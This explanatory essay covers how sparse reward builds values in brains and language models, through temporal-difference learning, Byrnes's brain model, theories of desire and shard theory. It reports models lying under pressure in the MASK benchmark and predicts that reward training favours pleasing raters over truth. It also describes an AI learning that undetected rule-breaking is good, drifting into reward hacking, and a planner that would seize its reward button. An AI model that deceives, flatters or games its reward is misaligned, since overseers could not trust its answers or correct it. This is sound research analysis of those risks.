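# How sparse reward shapes values in systems that learn mostly by prediction

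## Prediction, reward and what it means to value something

Predictive learning means guessing the next or missing part of the input and correcting the error. Brains seem to learn much of what they know this way, as do large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers call the resulting concepts and expectations a world model. Reward, a signal that something went well or badly, comes far less often than new input to predict. People and animals nevertheless pursue some ends and ignore others, and trained language models behave at least somewhat as if they do too. Neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how so little reward could produce those ends, and about whether the brain's mechanism also applies to language models.

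A system can represent a thing accurately without valuing it, as a chemist can know a great deal about salt without wanting any. It can also value a thing it knows little about, as a runner who craves salt at the end of a marathon may know no chemistry. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) points out that animals have receptors for light, sound and the taste of salt, but none for reward. A food's value reflects the brain's assessment of how useful it is for survival and reproduction, so a list of the food's physical properties would not include its value. Philosophers describe a similar contrast between beliefs and desires as a difference in "direction of fit": a belief succeeds when it matches the world, and a desire succeeds when the world comes to match it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to declarative sentences and desires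 to imperatives.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested honesty in language models by asking them factual questions to find out what they believed, and separately putting them under pressure to state something false. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to get more facts right (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but to be less honest (a correlation of −0.60). None of the leading models of early 2025 was honest in more than 46% of cases. However, a model that lies under pressure may still be following the instructions in its prompt, which would be a goal of a sort.

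A gap between knowing and acting can also have little to do with motivation. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), researchers showed models a verified record of a source that reported the opposite of every result. They then asked, in separate prompts, whether the source was honest and which of two new options would pay. On histories where Qwen models correctly called the source a liar, they still took its report at face value more than 80% of the time. Most likely, the models failed to apply a fact they could work out, rather than lacking any motivation to get the payoff.

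Evidence from people is mixed as well. *Rational, emotional, or both?* discusses some psychologists' view that people high in psychopathic traits can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reported the split described in its title. But *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard moral dilemmas test abstract principles and so miss part of the deficit. When that study separated judgments about causing distress from judgments about causing physical harm, psychopathic traits affected some of the judgments. Caring about an outcome and understanding it may therefore be partly linked in people, even if one can exist without the other.

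### How a language model learns

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. At each point in a document, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the one that actually comes next slightly more likely. The document supplies the right answer, so nobody has to grade the predictions. Sutton (1988) described this advantage of learning to predict, noting that the training examples come directly from the sequence of ordinary sensory input, without a teacher.

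Fine-tuning is any later training of a pretrained model. In imitation fine-tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example answers and the model learns to reproduce them word by word. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, and only the text differs. The model now predicts the kind of answer the developers want instead of whatever people happened to write.

In reward training, the model writes several answers, and a scorer gives each one a number. The scorer may be a person, a second model trained to reproduce people's judgments, or an automatic check such as running code. An algorithm then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

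A prediction error comes with the correct word, whereas a score shows only how good an answer was, not what a better one would have looked like. The learner may also get just one score for an answer of several thousand words. Such reward is sparse, meaning that it comes rarely or carries little information each time. Sparse reward also creates the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier thoughts or actions the reward should strengthen. If a long calculation fails because of one wrong sign, a score of zero does not identify the line containing the mistake. A rat that finds food at the end of a maze likewise has to work out which of its turns led there.

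### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning is a method for dealing with delayed reward, and Sutton's 1988 paper gave the first formal results about it. The learner keeps a value estimate for each situation, a learned guess of how much reward will follow from it. Whenever one situation gives way to another, the learner compares the old guess with what it now has reason to expect:

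error = reward + (discount × new value estimate) − old value estimate

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The learner then moves the old value estimate by a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate. This error, called the reward prediction error, can be large even when no reward has arrived. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of a chess player who thinks a position is poor because the queen is exposed, then two moves later finds the game going very well. The earlier position must have been better than it looked, and the player can raise their estimate of its value long before anyone wins.

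Suppose an experimenter repeatedly shows an animal a light, then plays a tone, then gives it juice worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 1, and all value estimates start at 0. Each trial ends with the juice, so the value estimate after it is always 0.

| Trial | Error when the tone follows the light | Light's new value estimate | Error when the juice follows the tone | Tone's new value estimate |
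|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial only the tone gains value, because it comes immediately before the juice and the light does not. The light starts to gain value on the second trial, because the tone that follows it now has value. In this way, value spreads backwards from the reward to whatever reliably precedes it. After many trials both estimates approach 1 and both errors in the table approach 0. A positive error remains when the light comes on, because nothing earlier predicted it.

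If the experimenter withholds the juice on the fourth trial, nothing follows the tone, so the error is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875 and the tone's value estimate falls from 0.875 to 0.4375. The light's estimate still rises to 0.6875 on that trial, because the tone arrived on schedule before the juice was withheld. The light loses value only on the fifth trial, when it leads to a tone that is now worth less than the light (0.4375 − 0.6875 = −0.25), so losses move back one step at a time, just as gains do.

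The method can also learn a lot from a little reward. A different animal might have heard the tone eight times and received juice after six of them. It has seen the light once, before one of the two tones that led to nothing. A learner that averaged the outcomes after each signal would value the light at 0. Temporal-difference learning, applied in small steps to the same eight trials until the estimates settle, values the light at 0.75, the same as the tone, because the light led to the tone and juice usually follows the tone, even though no juice has ever followed the light.

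Value estimates are predictions, so this is still a kind of predictive learning, but the learner predicts something different than in pretraining. Even if a learner knew for certain that juice follows the tone, it would have no use for the formula until something outside the formula assigned the juice a reward of 1.

### The parts of the brain involved

In a brain, physical structures have to make the assignment. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, holds much of the learned world model. The striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, receives input from nearly the whole cortex, and in the standard account the strengths of those connections store value estimates. Midbrain dopamine neurons each make roughly half a million contacts with other cells, so they can broadcast one signal widely. In many experiments, their brief bursts and pauses resemble the temporal-difference error.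 The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors quantities such as blood sugar and salt and acts to keep them near set levels. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord and includes the midbrain, has its own circuits for sensing and movement. Byrnes notes that in mice, a brainstem circuit that detects birds apparently connects directly to one that makes the animal run.

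The innate reward circuits, which determine what counts as rewarding, lie mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. They are the natural candidates for the source of the 1 in the juice example. It is much less clear how genetically specified circuits could recognise a concept that the cortex learned last week.

### Three meanings of "having a goal"

A system's values are the ends it is moved to pursue, not its value estimates. People who agree that a system has a goal may still mean different things by that.

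Someone who says that a system values an outcome may mean that it has a behavioural tendency, which is to say that it regularly acts in a way that brings the outcome about. Such a tendency is easy to observe but does not establish much, since a person who stutters has a tendency to stutter and no desire to. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) discusses a purer case invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn. "Radioman" turns on every radio he sees, gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. A language model that learned to open every reply with a compliment by training on example answers could be like Radioman and have no interest in whether the compliment pleases anyone.

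A stronger claim is that the system plans towards an outcome. According to the most widely held philosophical theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge, or to the shop if the fridge is empty, or ask a friend. An observer can test for such a goal by changing what the system believes and watching whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The theory has counterexamples. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will cause a double fault may serve that way without wanting to fault. A person can also apparently wish never to have been born, although no action could bring that about.

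The test is hard to apply to language models in practice because it requires the observer to know what the system believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle. Someone who knows that a dog wants food can predict what it will do from its beliefs about where food has been left unattended. For a language model, both the beliefs and the drives are uncertain, and in plain conversation what the model does is not clearly separate from what it says. Many combinations of belief and goal will therefore fit the same transcript.

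Timothy Schroeder's theory, set out in the 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*, ties goals to the system that learns from reward. The three faces are desire's connections with action, pleasure and reward, and Schroeder holds that only the last is essential. To desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, where "reward" means whatever sets off that kind of learning. Pober repeats an example from a later book by Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder. Juan, a beginner at dancing, steps back in rhythm with a more experienced partner, who smiles. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then the smile, or the approval behind it, is a reward for him and he desires it. The desire is the standing arrangement that would produce the signal, so Juan still has it when asleep.

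The case for the theory comes mostly from neuroscience. Schroeder argues that a single structure, the dopamine-releasing reward system, is the common cause of the things people associate with desire, including action, pleasure and some aspects of attention. Rats deprived of this system can still enjoy tastes, so pleasure seems to be separable from it. The theory also handles the Radioman case, because a disposition to turn on radios does not make a playing radio a reward. If the theory is applied strictly, a language model whose training has finished and whose weights no longer respond to reward would have no desires, however well it plans.

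Schroeder's theory of desire has some odd consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it implies that a creature could desire sunny days without feeling good about them or being inclined to seek them. A critical review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes another. Schroeder places some intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake, in the hypothalamic circuits that regulate blood sugar and salt. A hungry child who reaches for a roll would then want it only as a means to stable blood sugar, which the reviewer finds implausible. The objection matters beyond philosophy because an animal may end up wanting something other than what its reward circuit measures.

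Pober accepts that desire is linked to the reward system but places it in a different part of that system. His example is Homer, who remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child, buys one on a whim and feels his mouth water, then finds it far too sweet. On Schroeder's theory, Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it, so he did not want the bar itself. Pober thinks Homer clearly did want it. Pober also argues that a reward that arrives after an action cannot have motivated it, whereas an expectation of reward can. In terms of temporal-difference learning, Schroeder places desire in the reward and Pober places it in the value estimate. Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected that option because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober answers that desires may represent things too.

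The two versions differ on the first trial of the juice experiment. According to Schroeder, if the animal's brain will treat juice as a reward, the animal desires juice before ever tasting it, whereas according to Pober it starts to desire juice only once the tone, or some other cue, has come to predict it.

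## The view that fixed reward circuits attach value to learned concepts

Juice is an easy case for an innate reward circuit, because receptors on the tongue respond to sugar and the genome can specify a pathway from those receptors to the circuit. But people pursue many things that no receptor detects directly. For example, someone may work weekends for years to get out of debt, which is a concept in their learned world model. A theory that traces all values back to innate circuits has to explain how those circuits come to respond to such concepts. Steven Byrnes has developed one of the most detailed explanations, mostly in a series of posts called *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*.

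### Why the genome cannot point to a concept

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes proposes that the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and a few related structures at first send signals that help the animal no more often than chance. He compares them to an artificial neural network with random weights, or to an empty flash drive. They have innate features, such as their learning rules, their large-scale wiring and how fast different areas learn, but no innate content. Byrnes calls these structures, which make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, the Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth and includes the innate reward circuits and many reflexes.

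Where a brain stores a learned concept depends on that brain's history. Even genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in the mushroom body, a part of the fly brain that learns about smells. A genome therefore cannot contain an instruction to connect the "debt" neurons to a circuit for negative reward, or the "friend" neurons to a circuit for positive reward. AI safety researcher Alex Turner makes the same argument about the fear of death in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Researchers struggle to find the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network, and Turner sees no easier way for a genome to specify where the concept of death is in a brain. Byrnes usually calls this access problem the symbol grounding problem, a term borrowed from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

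The access problem applies even to simple visual patterns, such as the expanding dark shape overhead that triggers a mouse's innate escape from birds. A mouse that had to learn from experience what the shape means might be killed the first time it saw one. The mouse's visual cortex may eventually form a representation of expanding dark shapes. However, Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) that no genome could specify in advance which cortical neurons will hold that representation, or therefore connect them to the circuit that makes the mouse run. The detector has to be somewhere with innate wiring, and Byrnes places it in the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem.

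By the same reasoning, any sense that triggers innate reactions needs two processing systems, one innate and one learned. Taste has one area in the cortex and another in the brainstem. In fruit flies, smell signals go to both the mushroom body and the lateral horn. Byrnes thinks the two systems do different jobs, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden has cited such duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy engineering. The innate system responds to a few crude patterns that mattered to the animal's ancestors. A brainstem spider detector, for instance, will probably react to centipedes and miss a venomous spider that sits still. The learned system can recognize something as specific as the smell of one particular tree. The duplication fits Byrnes's argument well, although it does not rule out innate detectors in the cortex too.

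### From a thought to a judgment

An innate detector can explain why a person jumps at the sight of a spider, but not why the same person feels uneasy when told there is a spider behind them. In the second case, the only trigger is a sentence and the concept it brings to mind. To explain this, Byrnes proposes a layer of small learned predictors between the cortex and the innate circuits. He calls them Thought Assessors and suggests there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and parts of the amygdala.

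Each predictor has one innately fixed target, a signal in the Steering Subsystem such as the one for goosebumps or for crying. It receives input from many cortical neurons and gradually strengthens whichever inputs help it predict that target. The genome only has to specify the target, not the location of the spider neurons, because ordinary error-correcting learning will find them.

The full loop works like this:

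1. The cortex settles on a thought. Byrnes uses the word broadly, so a thought can be a plan, a memory or an interpretation of what the person is looking at.
2. Each predictor produces a guess about its own target, based on the cortical neurons active at that moment. The thought of eating candy raises the guess for a sweet taste.
3. Innate circuits combine the guesses with information from the body and from their own senses, such as hunger or pain. The result is an overall judgment of how good or bad the thought is, which Byrnes calls its valence.
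4. A positive judgment keeps the thought active, so that it can produce movement or lead to further thoughts. A negative judgment suppresses it, and the cortex comes up with another.
5. What happens next trains both parts. Each predictor moves its guess towards the signal that its target went on to give, and the cortex becomes more likely to produce the kinds of thoughts that received positive judgments.

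People often weigh options one after another in this way. They might picture the gym, then the café, and keep whichever idea seems better. Animals may do something similar. Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze and found activity that represented the path down one arm and then the other.

One of the predictors learns to predict valence itself, and its output is much like the value estimate in temporal-difference learning. The innate circuits usually follow this prediction, but they can override it when hunger, pain or another predictor's output indicates the opposite valence. Byrnes uses this override to explain why salt-deprived rats approach a salt cue they had learned to avoid. A learner with only one value estimate would first have to correct that estimate through experience.

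Having many targets also makes reward less sparse than it looks. If a meal produced only a single score, the brain would learn only that something about the meal was good. If the meal separately corrects the predictors for sweetness, salivation and fullness, the brain learns several things at once.

### How a cake becomes a goal

Byrnes's main example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake covered in marzipan. Someone who has never tried it takes a bite. Innate taste circuits respond to the sugar and fat, and because the person is hungry, they produce a reward signal. Meanwhile, the thought active in the cortex is something like "I am eating prinsesstårta". The predictions for sweet taste and valence were too low, so the predictors strengthen their connections from the neurons that make up that thought. This is credit assignment, which Byrnes says applies, to a first approximation, to whatever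 thought is active at the time.

Weeks later, with no cake in sight, the person happens to think of cake. The strengthened connections now raise the forecast of a sweet taste, the innate circuits assign the thought a positive value, and the thought stays. The person then starts to think of ways to get some cake. In the person's world model, dropping hints to the family before a birthday leads to cake and staying on the sofa does not, so only the idea of dropping hints keeps its appeal. The innate circuits receive only a higher forecast of sweetness, with no information about birthdays or hints, but that forecast is enough to keep the plan going.

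The result is a goal in the strong sense that the person plans towards an outcome. If they learn that the family will be away, their world model no longer predicts that hints will lead to cake, and going to the bakery becomes the better plan. The reward was a few mouthfuls of cake, and predictive learning supplied nearly everything else in the plan.

Some made-up numbers illustrate why Byrnes separates the forecasts from the judgment. Suppose the innate circuits multiply hunger by the forecast of sweetness, then subtract the forecast of nausea. With a sweetness forecast of 0.8 and a nausea forecast of 0, the birthday plan scores 0.8 when hunger is at 1, but only 0.08 after a large dinner has cut hunger to 0.1. If the person also feels sick and the nausea forecast rises to 0.5, the score falls to −0.42. The score changes even though the person has learned nothing new about cake. Byrnes notes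 that nausea does make even the idea of cake mildly unpleasant.

The brain can also assign credit to the wrong concept. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes feeling a flutter in her stomach on a date and taking it for love, then finding out that evening that she had the flu. Credit assignment can also turn a means into an end. When Byrnes got his first smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while he was taking it out without knowing why, because credit assignment had given the action a value of its own. On his account, the brain makes no deep distinction between things a person wants for their own sake and things that have usually led to something else the person wants.

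Byrnes infers from his own case that the predictors learn a lot from direct experience of a feeling and little from reading about it. He has never taken cocaine, and although he is sure it would produce intense feelings, the thought of taking it leaves him roughly neutral. Second-hand information can still matter when it brings to mind concepts that already have value. For example, a description of an unfamiliar cake may appeal to someone who has eaten other cakes.

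### Social motives

The value of a friend's approval is harder to explain than the value of cake because no receptor detects approval. Byrnes proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) that crude innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking turn on a signal in the Steering Subsystem whenever another person is around. In his account, a predictor then learns to turn on the same signal when someone only thinks of a person.

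The innate circuits also need information about what the other person feels. By adulthood, people have learned concepts for their own feelings, and predictors have learned that the concept of stress, for example, goes with actual stress in the body. Byrnes suggests that the person signal pulls attention away from one's own body for a fraction of a second, so that the active feeling concepts are those that fit the other person. If a colleague, Zoe, looks stressed, the concept of stress becomes active and the stress predictor responds. Because the person signal is on at that moment, the innate circuits can treat the response as information about Zoe. The predictor does not learn during these moments, so it keeps the association it learned from one's own body.

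Another innate variable tracks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. A friend's apparent pleasure then counts as good and an enemy's as bad, which would produce both compassion and spite. Byrnes thinks the same circuit would make people want to be liked. Eye contact is an especially strong trigger for the person signal, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at, so the pleasure the circuit detects at such moments is often pleasure about oneself. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes calls the two resulting drives Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

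Byrnes acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. He is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the shifts of attention, and much less confident about the particular drives, which he describes as "oversimplified at best". He does not know where in the brain the person signal or the friend-or-enemy variable would be. Some animal evidence tentatively supports the proposal, since rats will free a trapped companion if they are on friendly terms with it, but Byrnes concedes that they might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. In an earlier post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he offered his examples only as illustrations of the kind of algorithm that researchers should look for. The proposal still shows that innate circuits could respond to another person's feelings without any built-in concept of a friend.

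### Marblestone's support

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone broadly endorses this view in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. In 2016 he made a related proposal that evolution supplies the brain with many specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex. A cost function is the quantity that a learning system learns to reduce, such as the size of its prediction errors. Marblestone thinks AI researchers now understand network designs and learning rules well but have barely explored which training signals to use.

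Marblestone argues for many reward signals partly because survival and reproduction come too late for a young animal to learn from. Evolution therefore has to supply intermediate rewards suited to the species, such as those for play, exploration and attention to faces. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may learn in much the same way, but only the squirrel gets a reward for burying nuts. Marblestone finds Byrnes's explanation of how innate signals like these could use learned concepts the most surprising part of Byrnes's theory.

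Marblestone also gives some biological evidence. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionately large share of the cell types in a mouse's brain. This is expected if a learning system can repeat a generic design while each innate rule needs its own cell types. But a large collection of reflexes would also need specialized cells, so the finding supports the division into two subsystems more than it supports Byrnes's predictors. Fruit flies are a closer match to the predictors, each of which would have its own teaching signal. The flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to its own compartments of the mushroom body.

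The most relevant evidence comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times. During practice, dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it, and these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. So a reward signal can depend on something the animal has learned, and the animal's situation can switch it on or off. It is unclear whether a predictor like the ones Byrnes describes makes this comparison. Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated, and he expects testing it to take large brain-mapping projects and many years.

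### Objections

The division into two subsystems resembles the "triune brain" theory, but Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* that his account does not depend on it. According to that theory, which the neuroscientist Paul MacLean and the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized in the 1960s and 1970s, evolution added an emotional brain on top of a reptilian one, and then a rational neocortex on top of both. Byrnes agrees that the theory is wrong, since the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers. He thinks that both of his subsystems are ancient and have grown more elaborate. Species differ most in the size of the learning subsystem. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs.

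Byrnes also rejects the idea that a noble new part of the brain fights a primitive old part. A hunger striker may feel that the desire for food comes from the body and the desire for freedom from reason, but Byrnes thinks innate circuits give both desires their force. He criticises the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins on this point. Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals of its own, which conflicts with his claim that "we", meaning that same model, are trapped with an ignorant old brain that could ruin our plans for a better future.

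A more serious objection is that the cortex may have more innate content than Byrnes allows. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think natural selection gave people specialised mental modules. Others compare the newborn cortex to a network pretrained by evolution. If they are right, some concepts might form in predictable places, where the genome could connect them directly to reward.

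In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes replies partly by citing a 2023 review in which Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and only slowly comes to do so. Byrnes also argues that all parts of the cortex seem to run a similar algorithm, which would be hard to reconcile with their very different adult functions unless those functions were learned. The fine wiring in some input layers also looks random, so whatever receives signals from those layers would have to learn how to use them.

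This evidence is inconclusive. Infant studies are hard to interpret because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn. Researchers still dispute whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, since newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. An ability absent at birth could also be innate and mature later, as teeth do. Byrnes says most of his confidence comes from how many other facts he has explained by assuming that the cortex learns from scratch, which is hard for anyone else to check.

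Byrnes's account is compatible with some innate structure in the cortex. Rats easily learn to connect a taste with nausea or a sound with an electric shock, but they don't easily connect a taste with a shock or a sound with nausea. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea gets input from the taste area of the cortex and not from the areas for hearing. On this explanation, the genome can specify a region but not the neurons within it that stand for mushrooms. The access problem is therefore a matter of degree, and it would largely disappear only if concepts as specific as "debt" or "friend" turned out to have innate locations in the cortex.

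A genome might not need an address if it encoded a rough template of a tree and a process for finding whichever neurons respond most strongly to things that match. This is close to what Byrnes proposes, with the innate detector as the template and the predictor as the search. Such a method works best for things with a typical look, sound or taste. Debt has none of these, so its value would have to come from its links to things that do, such as an angry creditor or a cold house.

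### What the view predicts for fine-tuning

Byrnes developed his account with future, more brain-like AI in mind, and he doubts that it applies to today's language models. It still yields predictions as an analogy, in which the scorer used in reward training stands in for the innate circuits and pretraining supplies the concepts.

The first prediction is that reward training attaches value to concepts the model already has, and favours those that best predict the score. Suppose people rate a model's answers. "This answer is true" and "this answer will please the rater" both predict a high rating most of the time, and they give different predictions only when the rater is mistaken or easily flattered. In those cases the second concept predicts the rating better, so it should gain value at the expense of the first, whatever the developers intended. The order of training could also matter. Once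 one concept predicts the score well, little error is left to correct, so a rival concept that would have predicted it equally well gains almost nothing.

The view also implies that learning facts is not enough to change values. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes a learning process that updates the world model from one that uses reward to update desires. Someone who learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda may book a different flight, but does not want anything new. Applied strictly to language models, this suggests that imitation fine-tuning, which involves no reward, should change what a model knows and how it writes without giving it new values.

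The last prediction is that values keep drifting as long as reward continues. Each update brings the learner's desires closer to what the reward function measures, including its mistakes. Byrnes gives the example of an AI in a laboratory that sometimes breaks a rule without getting caught. The reward function registers only the success, so the AI gradually learns to treat undetected rule-breaking as good in general. On this view, more training with the same flawed reward function should lead to more reward hacking.

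Developers could stop the updates early, but Byrnes thinks a simple cut-off would be too crude because it would leave the learner with whatever values it had at the time. Those values might depend on accidents of training and might generalise strangely to new situations. He suggests that human compassion avoids some of the drift by updating selectively. The predictor that recognises other people learns only when someone is physically present, so a person can think about distant strangers for years, with no consequences, and not learn to stop caring about them. Byrnes does not have a general solution, and in his 2026 notes he still lists value drift among the dilemmas he is struggling with.

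## The view that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it

In Byrnes's account, innate circuits keep evaluating thoughts throughout a person's life. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, gives reward a smaller role. Pope was then a computer science PhD student at Oregon State University, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. In their view, reward makes the thoughts and actions that came just before it more likely in similar situations, but doesn't specify a goal. They see a person's values as the cumulative result of many such events.

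CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes the theory with the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. Over many occasions, these thoughts grow into a lasting influence on the person's decisions, which Pope and Turner call a shard. A shard affects decisions mainly in situations that resemble those in which the person was rewarded.

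Like Byrnes, Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain learns from scratch and that the genome cannot connect reward directly to a learned concept. But they try to rely on less innate machinery, mostly a few crude rewards such as the one for sugar.

### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to want juice. At first the baby has reflexes and makes some random movements. It grabs a pouch, gets it to its mouth and tastes sugar. Its innate circuits produce a reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever was active shortly before.

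Those circuits cannot detect which of the baby's movements led to the juice. In *Shard Theory* (2022), David Udell suggests they might follow a crude rule: strengthen every computation that started in the last 30 seconds. Such a rule would strengthen a stray kick along with the grab. But of the two, only grabbing reliably comes before juice, so over many pouches the grab keeps getting stronger while the kick fades or survives as a tic.

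The baby now has a simple habit of grabbing a juice pouch whenever it sees one. Even this habit needs predictive learning, because a pouch looks different from every angle. Predicting what it will see next, such as what is at the edge of its vision before it looks there, encourages the baby to form one representation that covers all these views. Reward can then strengthen a link from that representation to the grab. Without the representation, each reward would strengthen a response to one pattern of light.

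Later the pouch is behind the baby. By this time the baby's world model includes objects that are out of sight, so the baby can expect to see the pouch if it turns round. It turns, finds the juice and gets a reward, which strengthens turning round when juice is behind it. The reward is the same as it was at the first sip, but it can now strengthen this new behaviour because predictive learning has taught the baby to represent juice that is nearby but out of sight.

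An older child can plan, using a world model to predict that walking to the kitchen and opening the fridge will lead to juice, even if the child has never done both in that order. In the past, thinking of the taste of juice has made the child favor plans that ended in juice, so reward has strengthened that habit of thought too. Pope and Turner describe the juice shard as "bidding" for such plans. They mean that it is a learned influence on planning, not a small person inside the child, and that it acts only in ways that have led to juice before. If thinking about the fridge has never helped the child get juice, the juice shard has no special tendency to bring the fridge to mind.

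By this stage the child wants the juice itself rather than a reward signal. The child also wants other things, so if an interesting adult walks in, the child may go back and forth between the adult and the juice as one influence and then the other gets stronger. An agent with a single fixed ranking of outcomes would have no reason to do that.

Udell thinks reward alone is too sparse to train a capable mind from a random start, so he expects any intelligent system that learns from reward to need predictive learning as well. He is also puzzled that people get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and with no new punishment. Innate circuits that follow a crude 30-second rule should not improve like that. He suggests that people may learn to choose which memories they go over, but does not consider this a full explanation.

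### Why reward need not become the goal

In July 2022 Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that trained systems do not, in general, try to get more reward. He was objecting to an inference that many AI researchers made without noticing, that a well-trained system must seek reward because training selects systems that earn high reward. To make the claim testable, Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a person who was a reward optimizer would give up a pizza to have the reward signal that pizza causes.

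His argument is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that developers often use for reward training. In the simplest version, each update follows this rule:

change in a connection = learning rate × reward × effect of that connection on the log-probability of the action taken

Reward appears only as a multiplier. It determines how large the update is, while the connections that were helping to produce the action determine where the update goes. The network does not need to represent reward at all. (Turner later added that these updates can also create new patterns of thought, as well as strengthening ones that already exist.)

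Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's computations for recognizing trash, gripping it and finding the bin. Eventually the robot's world model includes the fact that the button changes the robot. Turner thinks the robot still wouldn't seize the button, because its decisions come from computations about trash. Pressing the button repeatedly would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and the trash would stay on the floor. Similarly, he thinks most people who know that cocaine is intensely rewarding don't take it because they care about their friends and their work, and can foresee what would happen to both.

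Turner argues that training need not favour reward optimizers, even if they would earn the most reward, because selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it during training. If a robot earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for earning reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people try to leave as many as possible.

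On this view, training a learner with reward does not show that it wants reward, though it could still come to want it. Turner accepted from the start that someone who bites into a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be could become more reward-seeking, because the reward would strengthen that thought. In 2022 he considered this unlikely to dominate in AI, since a system would learn to pursue other things before it knew what reward was. In 2025 he withdrew that argument for language models. Their pretraining text is full of discussions of reward and of machines that pursue it, so the relevant thoughts may be available from the first step of reward training. He still expects that ordinary reward training alone will not produce a reward optimizer.

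### Systems that search for reward

Turner limited his essay to "model-free" methods, in which a system learns what to do without explicitly searching through the consequences. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed with him, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A planning program can contain a world model and a formula for reward. It forecasts the results of many sequences of actions, adds up the reward for each, and carries out the sequence with the highest total. We can explain its choice without knowing which thoughts past rewards strengthened, because it computes the total anew for each plan. The program would seize the button if its world model correctly forecast that doing so would give the highest total.

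Turner conceded that AIXI, an idealized planner of this kind, would do so. In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, distinguishes systems that optimize directly from those that store responses that previously earned reward. He expects shards only in the second kind.

People plan too, so the distinction between planners and creatures of habit can't fully explain which systems aim at reward. It also matters how a planner scores its plans. In Byrnes's account, people score a plan by the learned appeal of the thought itself, which he distinguishes in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* from a forecast of future reward. A search that uses learned values of this kind can be very thorough and still not aim at reward. Turner's claim is therefore weakest for systems in which the reward formula itself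 scores the plans.

### Reward as evidence

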